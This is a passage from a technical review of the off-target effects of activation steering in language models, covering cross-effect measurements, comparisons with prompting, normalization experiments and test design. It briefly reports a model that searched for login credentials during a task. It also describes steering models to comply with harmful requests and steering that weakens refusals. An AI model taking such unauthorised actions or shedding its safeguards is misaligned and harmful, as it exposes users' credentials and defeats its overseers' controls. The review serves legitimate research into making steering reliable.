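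A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores of behavior j at different strengths of vector i. The average slope over all prompts is the entry in the matrix:

M_ij = mean over prompts of the slope of score j against the strength of vector i

Each matrix has more than 3,000 entries to test for side effects. Even if steering had none, testing each entry at the usual 5% level would produce more than 150 false positives. The researchers therefore used false-discovery control, which sets a stricter threshold so that no more than about 5% of the accepted effects should be false.

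| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors that their own vector reliably changed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Other behaviors affected by each vector, on average | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Size exceeded by the largest tenth | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Side effects were common but mostly modest. Their sizes are measured from the strongest push away from a behavior to the strongest push toward it. Going from no steering to the strongest push toward the behavior would change a score by about half as much. A few were large. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering toward minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92.

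These changes occurred at strengths where the text was still coherent, so a fluency check would not have caught them. Steering in random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, which suggests that the direction of steering matters more than its strength. That control covered only six combinations with one random seed.

The measurements are consistent across prompts and judges. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86. A second judge from another model family had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first on the answers it rescored.

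It is much less certain that people would see the same changes. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement with the judge met the standard the researchers had set for only four. Agreement was nearly perfect for empathy and detecting harmful intent but as low as 0.30 for one behavior. Individual entries are therefore weaker evidence than the overall pattern.

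### Longer answers and shorter ones

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models. Some vectors make a model elaborate more, which raises initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching and lowers brevity and punchiness, while other vectors do the reverse. A standard estimate of the number of independent patterns that matter gave about five, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled the entries.

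The main pattern in the scores does not seem to arise simply because the judge gave long answers higher scores on everything. If it did, the same pattern should dominate the scores of answers produced without steering, which also vary in length, but the strongest pattern in those scores accounted for only about 10% of the variance. A model in which steering changes length and length changes the scores explained at most 19% of the steering effects. Removing the statistical effect of length from the judge's scores left the main pattern in place.

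The models seem to have something like a shared setting for how much to elaborate, and many steering vectors change it. This may explain why some behaviors seem to compete. For example, an answer that volunteers next steps can't also stick to the question, regardless of what happens to the activations.

The pattern describes the total better than it describes individual effects. After the researchers subtracted it, 43 to 50% of the significant effects kept most of their size, so controlling for elaboration would still leave many side effects. Safety behaviors depended on the pattern less than other behaviors did in the Gemma models, but they depended on it strongly in Qwen2.5-7B.

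### Why similar directions are a poor guide

One way to predict side effects with little compute is to compare steering vectors. If the vectors for two behaviors point in nearly the same direction, amplifying one behavior should strengthen the other. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

For behaviors left out of the fitting, the cosine explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%, but the best version differed between models, and choosing one requires the matrix that the cosine was supposed to predict. Steering toward harmless goals can also weaken a model's refusals, and Ong and colleagues found that this can happen even when the cosine with the refusal direction is low.

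Part of the problem is that the cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A, so it has to predict the same effect both ways. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Across the three models, 18 to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways had effects with opposite signs, for a total of 187 pairs. When the researchers randomly split the prompts in half, nearly all of these reversals appeared in both halves.

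Similarity in meaning between the written descriptions of the behaviors predicted the measured effects no better, with rank correlations of only 0.07 to 0.10.

### Forecasting from text without steering

The reversals make sense if, as with autoencoder features, the direction that produces a behavior differs from the one that detects it. Ong and colleagues built a forecast on this distinction. The steering vector v_i represents what the experimenter writes into the activations. A separate direction r_j, which they call a probe, represents how to read behavior j from a later layer. Between the two layers, a matrix W approximates how the model transforms its activations:

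predicted effect of vector i on behavior j = (W v_i) · r_j

Suppose, as an invented example, that W changes nothing and there are only two dimensions. Behavior A has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.4), and behavior B has the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own behavior by 1, but steering A also raises B by 0.5, and steering B lowers A by 0.4. The cosine between the steering vectors is zero, which would predict no side effect in either direction.

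The researchers fitted W and the probes to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model. They tested the forecast on one steered behavior at a time and made all fitting choices without that behavior's measured effects. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
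| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar behavior already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by noise in the measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast beats the cosine but remains far below the limit. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could detect reliably. Across all 67 behaviors, the correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30. Feeding the probes the real change in activations after steering helped little or not at all, so most of the remaining error comes from the probes themselves.

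Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50 to 58%. However, the raw cosine got the sign right in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top 10%, and the difference from the forecast is within the range of chance. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and covers behaviors that have no working steering vector.

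The forecast is less useful for predicting the size of side effects. The behavior being measured explains 34 to 49% of the variation in size, while the choice of steering vector explains 5 to 15%, so some behaviors shift under almost any steering. Listing the behaviors that had shifted most under other vectors identified large side effects more accurately than the forecast did, though this requires having already measured the side effects of those vectors.

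### Steering compared with prompting

Some of these changes might come with any method of changing a model's behavior, so a fair test of steering has to compare it with other ways of achieving the same goal. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a set of tests called SteerScope to compare 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. Each method had to make a model bring a given concept into its answers, and most were tested on 500 concepts.

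One of the 15 measures scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2. Three describe how well a method generalizes and how much it depends on its training data. The other 11 cover side effects, including fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and false refusals. The researchers expressed the loss on each of these 11 as a fraction of the measure's full range and averaged the fractions. A combined side effect of 0.12 means an average loss of 12% of the range.

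Every activation method that raised concept expression more than prompting also had a larger combined side effect. The best of these methods, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt by changing the activations at every layer. In the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points, more than prompting did, but its combined side effect of 0.12 was also larger than prompting's.

Scores from a related test with 50 concepts and English questions show which measures got worse. Each value is a change on a scale from 0 to 2, with each method at the strength that gave it its best overall score.

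| Method | Model | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2B | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 2B | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 2B | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Prompting | 9B | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 9B | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 9B | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The difference-of-means vector did badly, reducing the smaller model's fluency nearly as much as it increased concept expression. The task itself causes some loss of relevance, because answers must bring in a concept unrelated to the question. But the task can't account for all of the vector's loss, since prompting produced three times the gain in concept expression with less than half the loss of relevance. In general, trained interventions had better tradeoffs than directions computed from average activations.

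Side effects also grew when the questions were in languages other than English. On Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish questions, the difference-of-means vector brought out the concept in the smaller model as well as it had in English, but fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance loss was larger in these languages for 11 of the 13 methods effective enough to compare in that model. Someone who measured side effects only in English could therefore underestimate them in other languages, even after confirming that the target effect was intact there.

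Weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to affect. In Gemma-2-2B, several vectors slightly raised accuracy on a general knowledge test. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses. A general effect of disturbing the activations would not depend on the vectors' sign.

### How far the verdict on prompting holds

In the combined score, a loss of fluency counts as much as a rise in false refusals, but not everyone would consider them equally bad. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights for the 11 measures and checked, for each set, whether any other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects.

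When weights were drawn at random with every set equally likely, prompting was unbeaten in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, these figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore find a better method than prompting, since the ranking of methods depends on the measure. The ranking by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

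The choice of weights therefore weakens the verdict only slightly. The choice of measures matters more, because no weighting can account for a side effect that nobody measured. None of the 11 measures covers flattery, political opinions or apparent expertise, where other researchers found some of the largest shifts.

Both models are also small by current standards. From the 2B to the 9B model, the loss of relevance fell from 0.48 to 0.20 with A-PSR and from 0.11 to 0.04 with prompting, so the gap narrowed from 0.37 to 0.16. It might close in much larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and larger models may follow prompts better, which would favor prompting. The narrowing could also partly reflect a difference in depth, because most of the steering methods acted at layer 20 in both models, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller one but less than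 halfway through the larger.

The only comparable evidence from a production model is Anthropic's preliminary finding that prompting and feature steering had similar off-target effects on political answers. This suggests that prompting may not have an advantage over steering for every kind of side effect.

### Comparing the results with the predictions

Steering a model toward one behavior can strengthen some other behaviors and weaken others. Steering toward initiative makes a model give more examples and fewer minimal answers, and adding an empathy vector can increase curiosity. Division by RMSNorm alone does not explain these changes, because it should weaken all features perpendicular to the amplified one equally.

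A rise in a behavior doesn't rule out division, because a feature that shrinks may have been holding the behavior back. Division has more trouble explaining pairs in which amplifying A strengthens B but amplifying B weakens A, since it should weaken the other member of the pair in both cases. Simple overlap between two feature directions should also have the same sign both ways. Opposite signs require something else, such as different directions for reading and writing a behavior, or later layers that respond differently to the two amplifications.

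The cross-effect matrix is also poorly suited to detecting division. When the target feature is absent at the start, division has the same effect at positive and negative strengths, so its effects cancel in a straight line fitted across both. In the following invented example, division lowers a score of 3 by 0.2 at both the positive and negative limits, while overlap changes it by 0.2 in opposite directions at the two limits.

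| Strength | Division only | Overlap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative limit | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.60 |
| Half of it | 2.95 | 2.90 | 2.85 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Half the positive limit | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.05 |
| Positive limit | 2.80 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Change according to the fitted line | 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

The last column would enter the matrix as a rise of 0.40, although the score never gets far above its starting value. Division would show up as curvature instead. Ong and colleagues tested for curvature and found a little. A straight line fitted significantly badly in 12 to 23% of cases, against the 5% expected by chance, but adding a curved term usually improved the fit only slightly.

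Ong and colleagues set each push as a fraction of the residual stream's usual length. The strongest pushes were at most 0.06 of that length in Gemma-3-4B and 0.1 in Gemma-3-12B, but between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. If a push this strong is perpendicular to the existing vector, the next RMSNorm shrinks everything else by at most 0.2% in Gemma-3-4B and 0.5% in Gemma-3-12B, but by 4 to 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet side effects were about as common in Gemma-3-12B as in Qwen2.5-7B, and about as large on the judge's scale. This also suggests that the shrinkage is not the main cause, since a loss of half a percent is unlikely to have changed behavior in half of all the pairs.

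Stronger steering may be different. In Claude 3 Sonnet, accuracy on knowledge tests declined at both extremes of steering strength. Division would cause such a decline, but so could any push that moves the activations far outside their usual range.

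## Experiments that test whether normalization is the cause

Steering can disturb other behaviors in at least four ways. The added vector can increase the norm of the residual stream, so the next normalization divides all the other features by a larger number. The added vector can also overlap with the directions of other features. The model may have learned in training that two behaviors go together. Finally, a strong push can produce activations unlike any in training, and later layers respond to them unpredictably.

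Most steering experiments change the residual stream's length and direction together, so they can't show which change causes the side effects. Researchers have recently begun to vary one while holding the other fixed.

### Same angle, different length

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six operations for steering models toward truthful answers, positive sentiment and non-toxic text. They tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All six operations used the same difference-of-means direction and acted on every token, three-quarters of the way through the network.

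| Operation | Keeps the vector's length | Gives every token the same final angle |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed amount | no | no |
| Add a fixed amount, then restore the length | yes | no |
| Add whatever amount reaches a chosen angle | no | yes |
| Rotate to a chosen angle | yes | yes |
| Rotate by a fixed amount | yes | no |
| Rotate to a chosen angle, then rescale the length | no | yes |

Adding a feature vector to the residual stream until it reaches a chosen angle gives the next block the same input after RMSNorm as rotating the stream to that angle. The two methods differ only in the length of the resulting stream. If a longer stream is harmful in itself, rotation should do less damage than addition.

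The two operations gave similar results at small angles, but at large angles rotation often caused a larger loss of accuracy on a knowledge test and a larger rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Preserving the length therefore did not reduce the harm when the angles were matched.

The last operation in the list shows the effect of length alone. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its unsteered value. The cosine measures how closely the steered vector points toward the target, and it equals 1 when the two align exactly.

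| Cosine with target | Length × 0.9 | Length unchanged | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 263 | 152 | 107 | 84 |

When the rotation is small, the vector's length hardly changes the effect on the targeted behavior. At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the vector by a fifth cuts the multiple from 152 to 84 but changes that effect by less than 2.5 percentage points.

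Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly amplified concept leaves too little room for other information in a vector of fixed length. This fits the geometry. If the vector starts with no component along the concept's direction, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 with that direction shrinks everything perpendicular to 71% of its original size. Lengthening the vector by a fifth brings this back to 86%, so what later layers add is less likely to obscure the other information.

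But an 84-fold rise in perplexity is still ruinous. The cause of the remaining damage is unclear because a larger angle both increases the loss from division at the next RMSNorm and moves activations further from those the model normally produces.

In a further test, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the vector's non-target content by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) while keeping the vector's length and its cosine with the target fixed. The divisor and the total amount of non-target content stayed the same, so only the direction of that content changed. Perplexity still rose by another 22 to 23% on average, and by 32 to 43% when they rotated the content toward the directions in which activations vary most. Division can't explain this rise, so changing what the rest of the vector represents must itself do harm. The test covered only eight combinations of settings.

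Preserving length also did damage in fewer cases than the comparison at matched angles suggests. When the researchers added the same amount to every token, restoring the length afterward made little difference. At high strengths, rotating every token by the same amount raised perplexity much more than adding and then restoring the length, although both methods preserve length. So how the push is distributed over tokens seems to matter at least as much as whether the vector grows.

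### Choosing what shrinks

If an activation's length stays fixed while the target feature grows, at least one other component has to shrink. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces COAST, a method for controlling which components shrink.

Suppose steering changes an activation from h to x, both scaled to length 1. The reading of another feature f then changes by f·(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all the other features gives

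damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of f fᵀ. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so the researchers replaced f with the model's activations on a sample of text. A change then counts for more along directions in which activations are usually large. COAST looks for the x with the least damage among all vectors that have length 1 and a chosen cosine with the target.

If every direction counts equally, the answer is a plain rotation toward the target. Otherwise, COAST starts from that rotation and reduces the damage step by step while keeping the length and the cosine fixed. In the invented example below, changes to feature A count nine times as much as changes to feature B.

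| | Target | Feature A | Feature B | Damage to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | none |
| Plain rotation | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| COAST | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Plain rotation shrinks both features by 20%, as RMSNorm would after an addition. COAST halves the weighted damage by protecting A and sacrificing B.

The researchers steered four models to comply with harmful requests and measured their accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. The table shows averages over all steering strengths.

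| Model | Compliance, rotation | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

COAST and plain rotation score nearly the same, so protecting the most heavily used directions had little benefit. This suggests that shrinkage of those directions was not the main problem, but the evidence is weak because average activation size may be a poor guide to importance. A direction with small activations could still carry information needed to answer a benchmark question.

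COAST's clear advantage was over adding a vector, with up to 20% higher accuracy at the same rate of compliance. In Gemma-2-9B, adding a vector strongly enough to reach 30 to 40% compliance reduced performance by 10 to 20%.

This seems to conflict with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that addition can do less damage than rotation. But they matched the angle at every token, while Nguyen and colleagues matched the rate of compliance. Nguyen and colleagues also compared COAST with ordinary addition, which they did not adjust to reach a chosen angle. The advantage of COAST and rotation may therefore come from fitting the intervention to each activation, and length may have little to do with it. The two groups also steered toward different behaviors.

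Nguyen and colleagues also report that their damage measure predicts lost accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5-14B. But each data point is a method at a particular steering strength. Damage rises and accuracy falls as steering gets stronger, so almost any quantity that grows with strength would correlate strongly with accuracy.

### Removing the overlap between vectors

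Overlap is easier to remove than division, because an experimenter can make steering vectors exactly perpendicular before using them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) did this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* with vectors for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered a Llama and a Mistral model, each with 8 billion parameters, up and down on one trait at a time. GPT-4o-mini then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each of the five traits.

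The table gives the difference between steering up and steering down, averaged over the five steered traits. For the other traits, the average uses absolute differences.

| | Llama, original vectors | Llama, perpendicular vectors | Mistral, original vectors | Mistral, perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the steered trait | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest change in another trait | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

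Making the vectors perpendicular to remove their overlap reduced the largest side effect by only about 7% in Llama and 15% in Mistral. With the original vectors, steering Llama toward openness changed neuroticism by 3.5 points, more than the 3.1-point change in openness. With the perpendicular vectors, neuroticism still changed by 3.0 points.

Division probably doesn't explain what remains, because comparing pushes in opposite directions cancels most of division's effect, as in the cross-effect matrix. For the same reason, this experiment could not have detected harm from division.

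Learned links between traits are a better explanation. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the vectors move the model along a broad social axis, since raising openness also raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion. The judge may add to this pattern if it scores a warm, cheerful answer highly on several traits at once.

Overlap isn't fully ruled out either, because a vector perpendicular to another trait's steering vector can still overlap with the direction later layers use to detect that trait.

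Making the vectors perpendicular may also reduce fluency. Fluency scores fell from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5 when steering toward extraversion, and by less for other traits. The higher scores come from the researchers' earlier study, though, so other differences between the two experiments could explain some of the drop.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* covers three sets of traits in three model families. It reports that vectors for the Big Five are already nearly perpendicular, whereas Bhandari and colleagues found substantial overlap. Vectors from a less carefully designed list of traits overlapped more. Even so, removing the overlap had a negligible effect on behavior, similar to what Bhandari and colleagues found.

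Behaviors can also move together when their vectors barely overlap. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, the largest cosine between the vectors for five agent traits was 0.086. Steering still moved the traits together along what appeared to be a single scale of how readily the agent acted on its own.

Overlap does cause harm when it comes from flaws in the examples used to build a vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a flaw. For each of ten concepts, they built one vector from examples on a natural mix of topics and another from a set in which about 90% of the examples shared a topic. They scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 on concept, relevance and fluency combined.

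The skewed examples lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the unwanted topic's direction. Removing that direction raised the score to 0.583, slightly above its original level. The researchers' method, which doesn't require knowing the topic, reached 0.543. It keeps directions along which the target concept varies and removes those along which the other concepts vary as much or more.

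This is good evidence that a contaminated vector can make steering much worse. It is compatible with the personality results, because an accidental topic can be removed from a vector without damaging the concept, while a learned association is part of the model. If the model has learned to associate openness with calmness, steering one will tend to change both, however carefully an experimenter cleans the vector.

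### Pushing in a random direction

Adding a random vector tests division more directly, because it should shrink everything else as much as a steering vector of the same length does. If division is the main cause of side effects, the random vector should cause similar ones.

In the study of 67 behaviors, Ong and colleagues found that random pushes hardly changed the scores. They did not match the strength of the random pushes to that of ordinary steering. The random pushes were stronger and should have caused more division, so the result is stronger evidence against division as the cause than it would have been at matched strength.

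It also counts against any explanation in which an unfamiliar push of this size disturbs behavior regardless of its direction.

Even so, the test has limited power to detect division. In Gemma-3-4B, the most common maximum strength was 2% of the stream's usual length. A push 7.5 times as strong would shrink perpendicular features by only about 1%, so its failure to change behavior is weak evidence of what a loss of 20 or 30% would do. And if Ong and colleagues calculated the random effect in the same way as the entries of their matrix, most of the effect of division would have canceled out.

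*VERS (2026)* describes a way to steer reasoning models by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, about 36 in each answer. Steering removed 99 to 100% of detectable doubt, even at the 50th paragraph. Repetition also fell over the course of the steered answers, but it stayed flat with a random vector of the same length at the same places. Here too the effect depended on the vector's direction, though edits at so few tokens are only a weak test of normalization.

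### Harm that builds up over a conversation

While a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If an experimenter steers every token, the cache fills with keys and values computed from edited vectors, and attention uses them to process all later tokens.

Steering earlier tokens doesn't directly change the current token's RMSNorm divisor, so harm that grows with the number of steered tokens needs another explanation.

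Xenos and colleagues also tested steering over 20-turn conversations. Other steering methods drifted, while theirs kept a joint score of 80% for expressing the concept and writing fluently.

They set each push as a fraction of the token's length, so the immediate loss from division should have been about the same in the last reply as in the first. The drift must come from something that accumulates. That could be the edited cache or the text itself, since a model that has written one bad reply has to continue from it. Recomputing the cache from the same text without steering would separate the two.

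Editing only a few tokens seems to avoid the problem. *VERS* edited each answer only at paragraph breaks and measured how much the edited cache entries changed the tokens that followed. It found very little change, whereas in earlier work it cites, editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns.

The strengths in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering (2026)* also depend heavily on which tokens the researchers edited. These are the highest they used with a difference-of-means vector:

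| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens of the output | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens of the prompt | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens of the prompt and output | 3 | 3 |

The maximum strength for steering all output tokens was 10 to 16 times higher than the maximum for steering all prompt tokens. The two should be close if division at each token were the only limit. One possible reason for the gap is that steering the whole prompt alters the only record the model has of what the user asked. The ratio is only a rough indication, because the researchers chose these maximums and did not measure where the model breaks down. The high values for output tokens also suggest that the effects of steering do not always build up quickly into a failure as the model writes, at least in short answers.

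*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs (2025)* describes a method that edits the cached keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. The argument for editing once is that repeated edits compound. The structure of a transformer layer implies a second difference from ordinary steering. Keys and values are computed from a vector that RMSNorm has already divided, so editing them directly does not increase that divisor. Comparing the method with ordinary steering therefore can't show which difference makes it more stable.

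Attention may also explain some of the harm within a single reply. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that steering damages reasoning and retrieval mainly by changing how queries match keys, which draws attention away from the tokens that matter. Their method limits this by preserving attention to a small set of important tokens.

Competition in attention is a different explanation from division by RMSNorm, but it also involves a form of normalization, because attention weights must sum to one. Evidence against RMSNorm as the cause of a side effect is therefore not evidence against competition in attention.

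### Observing the division and removing it

None of these experiments changes the normalization step itself. Other researchers have shown, in models without steering, that the step's divisor can affect what a model does.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, examined entropy neurons, which change how confident a model is without favoring any particular word. These neurons write mostly along directions that don't directly affect the word scores. But their output lengthens the residual stream vector, so the final LayerNorm divides the whole vector by a larger number and all the scores move closer together.

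For example, a neuron that lengthens the final vector from 10 to 12.5 in this way reduces a score difference from 2 to 1.6, and a preference from 88% to 83%. When the researchers held the LayerNorm divisor at its original value, much of the neurons' effect disappeared. This is direct evidence that a trained model can use division to regulate its confidence. A steering vector that points partly along ignored directions should have the same effect.

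Normalization can also strengthen the remaining signals when one is removed. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) switched off individual attention heads and found that the rest of the model often compensated for part of the lost effect. A change in the final LayerNorm divisor could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

In an invented example, a head contributes a vector of length 6 and everything else contributes a perpendicular vector of length 8, so the total length is 10. Before division, the head adds 3 to the correct word's score and the rest adds 4, so the normalized score is 7/10, or 0.7. Without the head, the length falls to 8 and the score becomes 4/8, or 0.5. With the old divisor it would have been 0.4, so the smaller divisor restores a third of the loss. Removing the head therefore enlarges the other contributions, which is the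 reverse of competitor suppression. As a result, switching off a feature to test its importance can underestimate it.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) replaced the input-dependent LayerNorm divisors in GPT-2 models with constants and fine-tuned the models to adapt. In GPT-2 XL, the average prediction loss rose by only about 0.03, and the entropy neurons stopped affecting confidence. Input-dependent division is therefore not essential for predicting text, at least in this family of models.

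None of the steering experiments described above used a model without LayerNorm. Adding the same vector to GPT-2 XL with and without LayerNorm would come closest to removing the suspected cause. Any side effects that remained without LayerNorm could not come from it, though they could still come from competition in attention or among the possible next words.

If a side effect disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning might have changed the features as well. Strong pushes could also do more damage without LayerNorm, since each block would receive them at full size. GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so the comparison could cover topics and sentiment but few of the behaviors that people now steer.

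## Designing a test for off-target effects

None of these experiments measures the target behavior, the side effects and the division step together, but an experimenter could do so on any model with public weights. Suppose the goal is to make a coding assistant warn users about security flaws in their code.

### Strengths and prompts

A test needs several steering strengths, both positive and negative, because results from a single strength can mislead. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a task in which the model searched for login credentials. The researchers steered it along a feature for unsafe and risky code. Negative steering reduced the searching because the model did the task by ordinary means. Moderate positive steering also reduced it, but because the model refused the task. In some other settings, moderate steering made the bad action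 more common and stronger steering made it rarer again.

Reporting each strength as a fraction of the residual stream's usual length at the edited layer lets others calculate how much division to expect. Yang and colleagues selected each method's strength on the same English prompts they used to score it, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look too good. Choosing the range of strengths on separate prompts avoids this problem. Ong and colleagues used only strengths at which the text stayed coherent. That makes sense for studying fluent answers, but incoherence is itself a side effect, so a test for off-target effects should report how often it occurs at each strength.

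Half of the code samples should contain a flaw and half should not. The clean samples are needed to count false alarms and calculate d′. Some of them should look suspicious, because even an oversensitive model may not warn about a program that only prints "hello". Ong and colleagues similarly included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones when testing refusals.

### What to measure

Experimenters should choose which other behaviors to measure before steering anything, because a search through the results afterward will always turn up some change. The 67 behaviors in the cross-effect study are a good starting point. Ong and colleagues kept a behavior on the list even when its own vector had failed to change it, because steering a different behavior can still shift it.

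The evaluation should include tests with definite answers, such as those Yang and colleagues used for general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. People should also rate a sample of the answers without knowing which ones come from the steered model.

Any list will miss something, so measure the shift in next-token probabilities on neutral text as well. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z and q(z) is its steered probability,

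KL = Σ_z p(z)·log(p(z) / q(z))

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If steering weakens a preference between two words from 88–12 to 76–24, the divergence is about 0.05 with natural logarithms. If it reverses the preference to 12–88, the divergence is about 1.5. The test should average the divergence over many positions in ordinary text unrelated to code, and also report the largest values, because a low average can hide a few drastic changes. KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed but not whether the change is harmful.

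### Controls

The test should include at least ten random directions, because a single one may be unusual. Each should have the same length as the steering vector, to match the division it causes. A vector of random numbers tests division most cleanly, but the model may barely respond to it. Randomly chosen autoencoder features are a stricter control, since they also test whether pushing along any meaningful direction would have the same effect.

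As another control, Yang and colleagues shuffled the positive and negative examples before computing the difference of means. This shows what the recipe produces from the same text when the concept is missing. Two random groups have nearly the same average, so the resulting vector is short, and the experimenter has to scale it to the real vector's length for a fair comparison.

Finally, the test should include a prompt that asks for security warnings. If the prompt also makes the assistant wordier, wordiness may come with the warnings whichever method produces them. The steering strength should be set so that steering and the prompt have the same hit rate, because otherwise the more effective method will tend to look more harmful.

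### Deciding what counts as an effect

A test of many side effects should control false discoveries, as Ong and colleagues did with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each effect has a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as large. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and accepts the first k effects. With 60 tests, a single accepted effect needs a p-value of about 0.0008 or less, but if the procedure accepts 20 effects, the largest p-value among them can be about 0.017.

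Count prompts, not answers, as independent observations, as Ong and colleagues did, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another.

A non-significant result does not show that steering had no effect. Ong and colleagues could not detect side effects smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points, so their matrix may omit many smaller ones. An equivalence test addresses this. The experimenter decides in advance on the largest change that would not matter, say two percentage points of accuracy, and claims "no effect" only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within that margin.

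Showing that steering has little effect on accuracy takes more data than most people expect. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the confidence interval for the difference between two independent runs extends about 4.8 points either way, so even identical scores would not rule out a loss of four points. Narrowing the margin to two points takes about 2,800 questions, or fewer if the analysis compares the runs question by question. Equivalence tests are common in drug trials, but steering researchers do not seem to have adopted them.

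### Tests adapted from gain research

Published steering experiments have used every step described so far except the equivalence test, but rarely all together. The next three tests are proposals based on the normalization model, and nobody seems to have used them to find the cause of a steering side effect.

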